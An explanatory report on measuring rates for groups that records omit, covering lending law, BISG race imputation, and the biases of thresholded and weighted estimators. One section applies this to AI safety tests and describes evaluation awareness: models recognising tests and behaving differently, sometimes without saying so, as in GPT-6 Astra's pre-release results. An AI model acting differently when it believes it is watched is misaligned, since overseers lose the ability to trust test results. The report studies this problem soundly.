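# Measuring behaviour conditional on properties auditors cannot observe directly

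## Why an auditor may need a rate for a group nobody recorded

Auditing a decision-making system often means measuring a rate, such as how often a bank approves loans for Black applicants, or how often an AI model does something harmful when it does not take the situation for a test. If the records show which cases belong to the group, the auditor only has to count. Often they don't, and the auditor has to estimate the rate from something related to the group, such as an address, which is harder to do well than it looks. Much of the work on this problem comes from American consumer lending, where the law keeps group membership out of the files.

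The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating against applicants because of race, religion, national origin, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, repeats this ban and also restricts what creditors may ask. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now maintains the regulation, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A car lender, for example, generally may not ask borrowers their race. This makes it harder for the lender to discriminate by race, but it also leaves the lender's compliance staff and government examiners without a record of race to use when checking whether borrowers were treated differently.

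The bar has exceptions, and these provide the recorded data that methods can be checked against. Mortgage lenders have to collect race, so researchers tend to use mortgage data for such checks. Some small-business lenders have to collect it too, and a court or an enforcement agency can order collection. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must then tell applicants that they need not answer. The Federal Reserve (2003), which wrote Regulation B at the time, described this self-testing exception in a memo on its revision of the rules. Outside lending, race can go unrecorded for other reasons. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that health plans lack race data on most of their members because collecting it is expensive and people fear what an insurer might do with it.

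The law on the other side, the ban on discrimination, is in dispute. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, treating someone differently because of race, from disparate impact, applying a neutral-looking policy that hurts one group more than another without a good business reason. On April 22, 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that, according to its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, gave July 21 as the effective date and thought it unclear whether courts would agree with the Bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over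 Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360, in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, counted it as the second suit against the rule.

The auditor's question still matters under the new rule because disparate treatment remains illegal. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules* specify that this holds "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". In each of the examples there, a lender treats similar applicants differently, either by demanding more paperwork from a minority applicant than from one who is not a minority, or by relaxing its standards for only one of them. An auditor can't look for that pattern across a whole loan book without some idea of who belongs to which group. If the Bureau's reading survives in court, a difference in approval rates will count for less as a violation in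 itself, but it will still be a reason to examine the loan files.

### The same problem in a chatbot and in a test

A company that runs a chatbot is in much the same position as the lender, though not because of a statute. Suppose someone wants to know whether the chatbot gives women worse answers than men. The conversation logs contain the answers but often nothing about the user except perhaps a name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used first names as a proxy for gender and race while acknowledging that demographic attributes "cannot be reliably inferred from names". OpenAI also used names in *How people are using ChatGPT*, which reported that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Those percentages cover only users whose names OpenAI could classify as masculine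 or feminine. Axios cautioned in *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) that the method can indicate broad trends but is not an accurate measure of gender.

Age is a more pressing case because the company acts on its guess. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses signals such as the account's age, the hours its owner is active and the owner's stated age to estimate whether the owner is under 18. When the model predicts that the owner is under 18, ChatGPT shows them less violent and sexual material. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, that "Age prediction is not perfect". An auditor may want to know how often ChatGPT shows such material to actual minors. Adults whom the model mistook for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or an identity card, so OpenAI learns some users' true ages. But a fifteen-year-old whom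 the model took for an adult, the kind of user the audit is about, has little reason to come forward.

Researchers can sometimes learn about users by asking them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, scored users on standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety and loneliness, then compared how the chatbots responded to different kinds of user. This method does not work for people in a company's logs who have not filled in the questionnaires.

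In the last case, the hidden fact lies inside the system under audit. Before releasing a model, AI companies put it into situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) states the assumption behind this practice, which is that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in ordinary use. The assumption can fail if the model recognises from cues that it is in a test and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and a test's designers cannot observe it directly. A model will sometimes write in its reasoning that a prompt looks like a test, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates this stated awareness from awareness that the model does not write down, so a transcript without any such remark does not show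 that the model was unaware.

Evaluation awareness has already made one prominent set of results hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and saw low rates of misbehaviour along with a good deal of evaluation awareness. The news site Transformer quoted Apollo's conclusion that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness. A more useful number would have been the rate of misbehaviour in the runs where Astra did not think anyone was testing it, but nobody has a list of those runs.

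Borrowers know their race and could report it if the law let the lender ask, but it is not obvious that anyone, including the model, can reliably report what a model believes about its situation.

### Notation

The three cases share a structure that is easier to handle with a few symbols. The symbols come from *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019), which is about lending. Applying them to chatbots and AI tests is this report's extension.

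The behaviour, Y, is what the auditor observes. It equals 1 if the system did it and 0 if it did not. For a lender, Y = 1 means an approval, while in a safety test it usually means a harmful action. The hidden property, A, is the group or context that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues write A = a for the advantaged group and A = b for the disadvantaged one. The proxy, Z, is whatever the auditor can observe that carries information about A.

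| | Behaviour Y | Hidden property A | Possible proxy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car lender | approves the loan | applicant's race | surname and address |
| Chatbot | shows violent material | user is under 18 | account age, hours of use |
| Safety test | takes a harmful action | model takes it for a test | remarks in its reasoning |

The proxy probability, P(A = a | Z), is the probability that a case belongs to group a given its proxy Z (the vertical bar reads "given"). If 70% of the people at a set of addresses belong to group a, an applicant from one of those addresses has a proxy probability of 0.7 when the auditor knows nothing else about them. Examiners have a standard method for computing these probabilities for race from surnames and addresses.

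The quantity the auditor is after is the conditional rate P(Y = 1 | A = a), the share of cases in group a where the behaviour occurs. It is easy to confuse with P(A = a | Y = 1), the share of approved applicants who belong to group a, which can be large just because the group is large. The gap is the difference between two conditional rates:

gap = P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)

Chen and colleagues call this the demographic disparity and acknowledge that it has flaws. Most obviously, it ignores everything else about the applicants, including whether they would have repaid. Kallus and colleagues therefore also define narrower gaps, such as the difference in approval rates among only applicants who would have repaid. These gaps still compare group a with group b, so calculating them directly also requires the missing column.

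### Two neighbourhoods

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented lender in a town with two neighbourhoods, one rich and one poor, with 100 applicants in each. Most of group a lives in the rich neighbourhood and most of group b in the poor one. The lender favours people with high incomes, but at any given income it also favours group b. The counts are calculated from Chen and colleagues' percentages.

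| | Group a | Group b | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 49 of 70 approved (70%) | 24 of 30 approved (80%) | 73 of 100 |
| Low-income neighbourhood | 6 of 30 approved (20%) | 21 of 70 approved (30%) | 27 of 100 |
| Whole town | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The true rates are 55% for group a and 45% for group b, a gap of 10 points in favour of a. Within each neighbourhood, however, group b's rate is 10 points higher than group a's. Group b still does worse overall because most of its members live where the lender turns most people down. Measuring the gap does not settle whether this is unfair, which is a legal and ethical question. The auditor's first difficulty is measuring the gap at all.

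The auditor has the lender's file, which gives an address and a decision for each application but no race, and census figures on the racial mix of each neighbourhood. The file gives the approval rates in the right-hand column, 73% and 27%. If the applicants from each neighbourhood have the same mix as its residents, which a real auditor would have to check, the census gives the proxy probabilities of belonging to group a, 0.7 for an applicant from the high-income neighbourhood and 0.3 for one from the low-income neighbourhood. Neither source contains the four cells in the middle of the table, which split the approvals by group.

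Much of the theory expresses the missing information as a covariance, which measures how far two things go together. For two yes-or-no facts, the covariance is the share of cases in which both hold minus the product of their separate shares, which is the share one would expect if the facts were unrelated. In the whole town, 55 of the 200 applicants (27.5%) both belong to group a and got a loan. Half the applicants belong to group a and half got loans, so the expected share is 25% and the covariance is 0.275 − 0.25 = 0.025. A positive covariance means that the lender approves group a more often than group b, and zero would mean equal rates. Inside the high-income neighbourhood the covariance is 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.73 = −0.021, and inside the low-income one it is 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.27 = −0.021. Dividing a covariance by the share of people in group a and by the share outside it gives the gap in approval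 rates, so the gap for the whole town is 0.025 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The auditor cannot calculate any of these covariances, because each one requires a count of approved people in group a.

### What more data cannot fix

The auditor's answer can be wrong in two ways that people often confuse. The more familiar is sampling error. Another hundred applicants from the same neighbourhood might have produced 70 approvals or 77. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 100), or about 4.4 percentage points. With 10,000 applicants it falls to 0.44 points, so a large enough lender's approval rates have almost no sampling error.

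A hypothetical rival lender in the same town illustrates the second kind of error. In the high-income neighbourhood, it approves 48 of the 70 applicants from group a and 25 of the 30 from group b. In the low-income neighbourhood, it approves 2 of the 30 from group a and 25 of the 70 from group b. The neighbourhood totals are 73 and 27, the same as before, but each group has 50 approvals out of 100, so the gap between the groups is zero.

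The auditor's figures for the two lenders are identical, and they would stay identical if each lender had a million times as many customers in the same proportions. The auditor would then know almost exactly that the approval rates are 73% and 27% and that the mixes are 70–30 and 30–70, but both explanations would still fit those numbers. Statisticians say that the data do not identify the gap, meaning that more than one value of the gap would fit even an unlimited amount of this kind of data.

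Kallus and colleagues attribute the failure to how the data are split. One dataset links the outcome to the proxy, another links the group to the proxy, and none links the outcome to the group. Without a common identifier, such as a social security number, nobody can match the records person by person. They prove that, except under conditions they call "unrealistically strong", the two datasets cannot determine the gap, and they call any single estimate of it "fundamentally spurious". Their own method treats the two kinds of error separately, first working out which gaps are consistent with the data and then adding a margin for the finite sample. Chen and colleagues reach a compatible result by deriving formulas for the error that remains in proxy-based estimates as the number of cases grows without limit. In general, that error is not zero.

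A precise estimate can still be badly wrong, because the confidence interval that statistical software reports usually reflects only sampling error. An auditor with ten million loan records can get a very narrow interval around a number that is wrong by 20 points. Similarly, running an AI model through ten times as many scenarios gives a more precise estimate of how often it misbehaves overall, but not of how that misbehaviour divides between runs where the model suspected a test and runs where it did not. To tell the first lender from its rival, the auditor needs at least some cases in which outcome and group are both recorded, or an assumption that can replace them.

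## How examiners infer race from a surname and an address

Every loan file contains a surname and an address, and each carries some information about race. The standard way to combine them is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which produces a probability for each racial group instead of a single guess. Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed it in 2009 and tested it on members of health plans. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, list uses of it in health care, voting-rights cases and advertising, as well as in the government's settlement with the car lender Ally Financial.

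### From a name and an address to a probability

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the procedure the agency's examiners followed. They began with a Census Bureau table of surnames shared by at least 100 people. For each name, the table gives the percentage of people who identify as Hispanic, White, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, or multiracial, with Hispanic people counted only as Hispanic. In the 2000 census, 73% of people named Smith were White and 22% were Black, so an applicant named Smith started with those probabilities. For a double surname like Smith-Jones, examiners looked up Smith first and tried Jones only if Smith was missing. About a tenth of the population has a surname too rare for the table, and the CFPB left such applicants out of its analysis.

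Next, mapping software places the address in a census block group, the second-smallest area in the census hierarchy. If the software cannot find the exact building, the examiner uses the five-digit zip code instead. The examiner then uses census counts to calculate what share of the country's Black adults live in that area, what share of its White adults do, and so on for all six groups.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then combines the two. The proxy Z is now a pair, surname s and area g, and the probability of belonging to group r is

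P(A = r | s, g) = P(A = r | s) × P(g | A = r) / (sum of the same product over all six groups)

The first factor comes from the surname table and the second from the area counts. Dividing by the sum makes the six probabilities add up to 1.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. In an invented example, a group makes up a fifth of the population, so the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 4. Its members are five times as likely as other people to have the applicant's surname, and twice as likely to live in the applicant's area. The surname raises the odds to 5 to 4, a probability of 5/9, or 56%. The address doubles the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of 10/14, or 71%. Some analysts then assign people to a group only if the probability is at least 80%, which would leave this applicant unclassified.

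An address can also lower the probability that a person belongs to a particular group. The CFPB gives the example of someone named Smith who lives in California, treating the whole state as the area for simplicity. California has 6% of the country's Black adults, compared with 12% of all adults, so the probability that this person is Black falls from 22% to 17%. The state has 28% of the country's Hispanic adults, so the probability that the person is Hispanic rises from 1.6% to 5.4%.

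### Where the assumptions fail

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) proves that these probabilities are correct if the census tables are accurate for the people under study and if surname and address are independent given race. The second condition means that once you know someone's race, also knowing their surname doesn't help you predict where they live.

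The census tables are never fully accurate, because the census undercounts minority groups, it goes out of date as people move, and the Census Bureau adds noise to protect privacy. For a lender, the larger problem is probably that the racial mix of applicants differs from that of residents. In 2010, according to the CFPB, Black people were 12% of American adults but 6% of mortgage applicants, and Hispanic people were 14% of adults but 7% of applicants. If the invented group is similarly underrepresented among applicants, so that the starting odds should have been 1 to 8, the final odds are 1.25 to 1 and the probability is 56%, not 71%. McCartan and colleagues recommend using the racial mix of the population under study where it is known, but an examiner of car loans usually doesn't know it.

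Using small areas can also introduce errors. If the census counted no Asian residents in a block, the area factor for Asians is zero, which makes the resulting probability zero even for someone whose surname is almost exclusively Asian. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022) studied this problem in *Addressing Census data problems in race imputation*, using voters whose race was on record. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. Random guessing would score 50%. In the supplement, they report 91.4% for Asian voters in blocks where the census had counted some Asian residents, but 82.2% for Asian voters overall.

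Rare surnames are also more common in some racial groups than in others. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) compared the 2020 surname table with voter files in Florida and North Carolina. The table lacked the surnames of 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters, against 6 to 11% of white voters. Dropping these people therefore excludes a larger share of some minorities than of the majority. If an analyst keeps them, their race must be inferred from the address alone, and Dasanaike and Imai found that this barely beat a baseline guess for Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames.

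The independence assumption fails mainly because the racial categories are broad. "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian, Korean, Filipino and other descent, who have different surnames and often live in different places. Greengard and Gelman give the example of Fort Lee, New Jersey, where Korean surnames are common, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese. BISG uses the same area factor for every Asian surname, so it tends to understate the probability that a Fort Lee resident with a Korean surname is Asian.

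To isolate the error caused by the independence assumption, Greengard and Gelman built the surname and county tables from the same voter file they tested on, which made the tables exact. BISG overestimated the number of Hispanic voters in Florida in 2020 by only 1.9%, but it undercounted them in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. Overcounts in a few counties offset these undercounts in the statewide total. A lender that operates in only part of a state cannot rely on the errors cancelling.

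### The CFPB's test on mortgage applicants

The CFPB tested BISG on mortgages, where lenders do record race. Several lenders supplied 216,798 applications from 2011 and 2012 that included a name, an address and the applicant's reported race. The Bureau dropped 26,363 of them (12%), nearly all because the surname was not in the census table, and calculated probabilities for the other 190,435. It then compared those probabilities with the race applicants had reported. The cutoff column below adds up the CFPB's counts of applicants whose probability was 80% or higher.

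| Group | Reported | Sum of BISG probabilities | Assigned at an 80% cutoff | Chance of ranking a member above a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 143,432 | 94% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 5,210 | 95% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 8,314 | 94% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 7,411 | 97% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 2,612 | 3 | 68% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 248 | 431 | 6 | 68% |

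BISG ranked applicants well for the four largest groups. It scored 95% for Black applicants, compared with 87% for surnames alone and 90% for addresses alone. The address added little for Hispanic and Asian applicants because surnames alone already distinguished them well. BISG performed poorly for the two smallest groups, as the CFPB acknowledged.

The counts were less accurate than the rankings. BISG overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants by 4% and the number of Black applicants by 20%. The CFPB thought this might be because mortgage applicants differ from the general population. The error is clearest in the middle of the probability range. Among the 3,101 applicants to whom BISG assigned a 30% to 40% probability of being Black, the average probability was about 35%, but only 23% reported being Black. Statisticians call such probabilities badly calibrated because they do not match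 the actual frequencies.

The 80% cutoff made the counts much worse. It undercounted Hispanic applicants by 25%, and 13% of the people it labelled Hispanic were not Hispanic. By the CFPB's counts, only 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants met the cutoff to be classified as Black, so it missed 61% of them.

The cutoff discarded all 1,407 applicants who, like the invented applicant above, had a probability between 70% and 80%, although 963 of them were Black. The CFPB therefore used the probabilities directly.

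The Bureau tested BISG on mortgage applicants rather than car buyers, so the error figures may not carry over to the loans it wanted to examine. It checked whether BISG predicted race, but not whether a gap in approvals or prices calculated from BISG matched the gap calculated from reported race. According to its code page, the Bureau has since updated the inputs, adopting a longer surname list in April 2017 and 2020 area counts in April 2024.

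### Repairs to the method

Examiners can improve the estimate by adding the first name, which multiplies the odds by a third factor. This assumes that first names are independent of surnames and addresses given race. It also requires a table of first names by race, and for years the sources were small. Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled 4,250 first names from mortgage applications. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) now covers 53,615. How much first names help seems to depend on the population. Dasanaike and Imai found that they recovered much of the accuracy lost for voters with unlisted surnames. But Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, saw no meaningful improvement among LinkedIn members.

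Other methods correct for gaps and errors in the census tables. Dasanaike and Imai use a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers, so that names with similar spellings or origins get similar numbers. They then train a second model on the listed names to estimate racial probabilities for the unlisted ones. A version that uses the full name improved predictions most, especially for Hispanic and Asian voters with unlisted surnames. Imai and colleagues address the zero counts by treating the census figure as a measurement with error, so a recorded zero no longer rules a group out.

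Greengard and Gelman correct the totals by raking, an old survey technique that rescales a table until its rows and columns add up to known figures. They start with BISG's estimated number of voters for each combination of surname, county and race, and rescale these estimates to match the voter file's count for each surname in each county and a census survey's estimate of the state's racial mix. In Florida in 2020 this cut the average error in estimated group sizes from 10% to 4%, and in North Carolina from 7% to 3%. An examiner could count surnames by county in any lender's files, but would also need to know the racial mix of the lender's applicants.

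All these methods start from a table of names by race, which few countries publish. *lBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with a list of typical names for each group. A researcher can take the lists from existing records or ask a language model to write them. Software scores every name in the data by how closely it resembles each list and puts names with similar scores into clusters. It then compares areas to work out how common each cluster is within each group.

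For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of one town and 50% of another, and names from one cluster belong to 3% of people in the first town and 11% in the second. Let x be the share of the group with such a name, and y the share of everyone else. Then 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.03 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.11, which gives x = 21% and y = 1%. Names in this cluster are 21 times as common in the group as outside it, and we can use that ratio in Bayes' rule as before. The calculation assumes that x and y are the same in both towns. This is a weaker assumption than BISG's, because the frequency of individual names can vary from place to place as long as the cluster's total share stays the same within the group and among everyone else.

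Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on voters in Florida and North Carolina, using surname lists that Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote. The method nearly matched ordinary BISG for white voters in both states and for Hispanic voters in Florida, but did worse for Black and Asian voters. The Asian list was particularly weak, since only 17% of Florida voters with a surname on it were Asian. It includes Lee, for example, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

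Inferring race is harder where nobody has published each group's share of the local population. The method must then estimate those shares from each group's list of names, and it assumes that nobody in one group has a name on another group's list. Chasalow and colleagues tried this on the 1900 US census, which recorded Chinese and Japanese residents separately. Even after they removed every name on the Chinese list that also appeared on another group's list, only 19% of the people with a name on it were Chinese.

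### LinkedIn's encrypted version

A company that estimates its users' race creates a privacy problem because it ends up with a file of guesses about them. LinkedIn wanted to measure racial gaps in its AI systems without keeping such a file. About 6% of its US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, but these responses are too few and too unrepresentative to use alone. Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe a protocol that combines them with BISG and splits the work between a testing team, which handles race, and a product team, which holds each member's results, such as whether an AI system made an error about them.

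The testing team starts by changing about 5% of the survey answers at random, so that no recorded answer is certain to be true. It also lowers any probability above a cap, 82.5% by default, and spreads the difference over the other groups. This makes it hard to tell a survey answer from a BISG estimate. The teams then proceed as follows:

1. The testing team encrypts the member IDs and race probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes the originals.
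2. The product team encrypts the IDs again with its own key, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own table of encrypted IDs and results.
3. The testing team adds its encryption to the IDs in the product team's table. The order of the two layers makes no difference, so each member now has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The team matches the rows without learning whose they are, then deletes the IDs.
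4. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities but cannot decrypt the results. The encryption on the results still allows addition and multiplication by known numbers, so the team can calculate a weighted total for each race.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals.

The testing team briefly holds individual race estimates at the start. The protocol guarantees only that neither team ever learns all three of a member's identity, race probabilities and results.

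In a trial that did not encrypt the results, Badrinarayanan and colleagues estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier LinkedIn analysis of survey answers alone had found 34.6% and 33.4%. Both analyses found a higher share among white members, but their populations differ too much for the earlier one to validate the new estimates. The random changes also distort the estimates, a problem Badrinarayanan and colleagues leave to future work.

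### Why a calibrated proxy can still give the wrong gap

Even perfect probabilities would not determine the size of a gap. In the town with two neighbourhoods, the auditor's probabilities were exactly right but were consistent with two lenders that had different gaps.

McCartan and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be. They estimated the difference between the shares of Black and white voters registered as Democrats in North Carolina's voter file, where BISG's probabilities were accurate and generally well calibrated. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points, but the most popular way of calculating it from BISG gave 24.1. BISG assigns identical probabilities to a Black voter and a white voter with the same surname and address, but the two still tend to register with different parties.

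## Why estimates built on a proxy are biased

An auditor who has a proxy probability for every applicant still has to turn those probabilities into an approval rate for each group. Auditors mostly do this by thresholding or by weighting. In the town with two neighbourhoods, where the true gap is 10 points, thresholding gives a gap of 46 points and weighting gives 18.4.

The thresholded estimator labels each applicant with the group whose probability exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.5 or 0.8. It drops applicants with no probability above the cutoff and compares approval rates as if the labels were true. A common variant labels everyone with their most likely group. In the town, a cutoff of 0.5 labels all 100 applicants from the high-income neighbourhood as group a, since each has a 0.7 probability of belonging to it, and all 100 from the low-income neighbourhood as group b. The estimated group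 rates are therefore the neighbourhood rates, 73% and 27%.

The weighted estimator, which Chen and colleagues proposed as an alternative, labels nobody. An applicant with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a person in group a and 0.3 of a person in group b:

weighted rate for group u = (sum of P(A = u | Z) × Y over all applicants) / (sum of P(A = u | Z) over all applicants)

This gives (0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27) / (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 100) = 59.2% for group a and 40.8% for group b.

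### What weighting leaves out

Weighting divides each neighbourhood's approvals between the groups in proportion to their numbers. Group a makes up 70% of the high-income neighbourhood, so it gets credit for 70% of the 73 approvals there, or 51.1. It actually received 49, because this lender favours group b among people with the same income. In the low-income neighbourhood, group a gets credit for 8.1 approvals but actually received 6. Weighting therefore credits the 100 members of group a with 4.2 too many approvals, so their estimated approval rate is 59.2% instead of the true 55%.

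The general formula follows the same steps. Write 1{A = u} for a variable that equals 1 if the applicant belongs to group u and 0 otherwise, and E for an average over all applicants. As the number of applicants grows, the two rates approach

weighted rate = E[P(A = u | Z) × P(Y = 1 | Z)] / P(A = u)

true rate = E[P(A = u and Y = 1 | Z)] / P(A = u)

The denominators are the same. At any one value of the proxy, the true numerator is the share of applicants who belong to the group and also got a loan, while the weighted numerator is the product of the two separate shares. The true numerator minus the weighted one is, by definition, the covariance between membership and approval at that value of the proxy. Subtracting the true rate from the weighted rate gives Chen and colleagues' result:

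bias for group u = −E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

In the town, the covariance for group a is −0.021 in each neighbourhood and half the applicants belong to group a, so the bias is 0.021 / 0.5 = 0.042, the same 4.2 points. For group b the covariance has the opposite sign, so the bias is −4.2 points. Together the two biases widen the gap by 8.4 points, from 10 to 18.4.

The overall covariance between membership and approval, 0.025, is the sum of a part from differences between neighbourhoods and a part from differences within them. In the high-income neighbourhood, group a's share is 0.2 above the town average and the approval rate is 0.23 above it. In the low-income neighbourhood, both are below average by the same amounts. The between-neighbourhood part is 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046, so the within-neighbourhood part is −0.021. The auditor can calculate 0.046 from the file and the census, and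 dividing it by 0.5 × 0.5 gives exactly 18.4 points. Weighting is equivalent to assuming that the within-neighbourhood part is zero.

Weighting sometimes gives the correct gap. Chen and colleagues describe a lender that approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. The true gap is 40 points, because 70% of group a and 30% of group b live in the high-income neighbourhood, and weighting also gives 40. McCartan and colleagues suggest a more realistic case, a manager who screens job applications on paper. The manager may react to a name or an address but cannot see the applicant's race, so weighting works if the proxy contains everything the manager used. Weighting also works for an algorithm if the proxy includes all of its inputs. For a lender's algorithm, this would require the probability of each race given income, credit history and any other inputs,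 which BISG does not supply.

The assumption usually fails in ordinary lending. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) call it unsound in most fair-lending work in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, because race is associated with economic differences that a surname and an address only partly capture.

The formula at least shows the direction of the error. If the lender approves group a more often than group b among people with the same proxy value, weighting understates the gap in group a's favour. If it approves group b more often, as in the town, weighting overstates that gap.

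### Two errors in thresholding

Thresholding can both include people from outside a group and leave out some of its members. In the town, the label "group a" covers 70 members of group a and 30 members of group b, all from the high-income neighbourhood. Their loan approval rates are 70% and 80% respectively, so the estimate for group a is 73%. The label leaves out the 30 members of group a who live in the low-income neighbourhood, only 20% of whom got loans. The true rate across all 100 members is 55%. Including the outsiders accounts for 3 points of the 18-point error, and leaving out the low-income members accounts for the other 15.

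In general,

bias for group u = D₁ × (share of people labelled u who are outsiders) − D₂ × (share of group u that the label misses)

where D₁ is the outsiders' approval rate minus that of the members the label catches, and D₂ is the missed members' approval rate minus that of the members it catches. Chen and colleagues write this with three coefficients, which reduce to these two shares. D₁ compares different groups in similar neighbourhoods. D₂ compares members of one group in different neighbourhoods. For group a, D₁ is 0.1 and D₂ is −0.5, so the bias is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.18. Group b's error is the mirror image, 18 points too low, which is how a gap of 10 becomes one of 46.

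The two errors can add up, as they do here, or offset each other. The table adds two invented lenders to Chen and colleagues' examples. The first favours group a within each neighbourhood. It approves 54 of 70 members of group a and 19 of 30 members of group b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 11 of 30 members of group a and 16 of 70 members of group b in the low-income one. The second ignores income and approves 70% of group a and 30% of group b in both neighbourhoods. All figures in the table are percentage points in group a's favour.

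| Lender | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody else | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours group b within each neighbourhood (the running example) | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Favours group a within each neighbourhood | 30 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Looks only at group membership | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |

The second and third lenders have the same neighbourhood totals, so each method gives both lenders the same estimate. The weighting estimate is too high for one and too low for the other. For the last lender, thresholding understates the gap by more than half. Approval there doesn't depend on the neighbourhood, so missing some members of a group doesn't bias its estimated rate, but wrongly including people from the other group moves it towards that group's rate.

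The estimate also depends on the cutoff. A higher cutoff usually mislabels fewer outsiders as members but misses more actual members, so it gives more weight to differences between neighbourhoods. In the town, any cutoff from 0.5 to just below 0.7 gives an estimate of 46 points. At 0.7 or above, nobody gets a label, so there is no estimate.

### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Chen and colleagues tried both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 for which lenders had recorded race, location and outcome. The public version of these records omits names, so the proxy was location alone. They based each applicant's race probabilities on the racial mix of adults in the applicant's census tract, which is larger than a block group. For example, they gave every applicant from one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, an 86% probability of being white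 and a 10% probability of being Black.

Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Its estimate for white applicants was about right, but its estimates for the other two groups were too low. The Black applicants it identified lived in heavily Black tracts, where incomes and approval rates tended to be lower, while those it missed lived in more mixed tracts and were approved more often. The same was true of Hispanic applicants. The applicants it wrongly included in each group narrowed the estimated gaps, because white applicants tended to be approved more often than their Black and Hispanic neighbours, but this effect was smaller.

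The overstatement grew with the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, so the strictest version left out most of the data and relied on the most segregated tracts. Chen and colleagues advise against choosing a low cutoff on this basis, because the error shrank only where two opposing errors happened to offset each other, which might not happen in another dataset. Without recorded race, an auditor cannot find the cutoff at which the two errors cancel.

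Weighting understated the same gaps. The formula predicts an understatement when white applicants have a higher approval rate than Black or Hispanic applicants in the same tract, and most people lived in tracts where this was true.

The pattern did not hold for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants. Thresholding could overstate or understate their gap with white applicants, and weighting understated it only slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute this to where people live. Asian applicants were more likely to live among other groups, and their economic position was closer to that of white applicants.

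### When both methods understate the gap

Chen and colleagues suspected that the same mechanism explained why earlier researchers had found BISG exaggerating gaps, since BISG also uses addresses. But adding surnames and changing the outcome can reverse the result, as happened with North Carolina's voter file. The true Black-white gap in Democratic registration there was 54.6 points. McCartan and colleagues estimated it at 24.1 points by weighting, 32.5 points by labelling each voter with their most likely race, and 48.5 points with their own corrected method. They used a random sample of a million voters, so sampling error was negligible.

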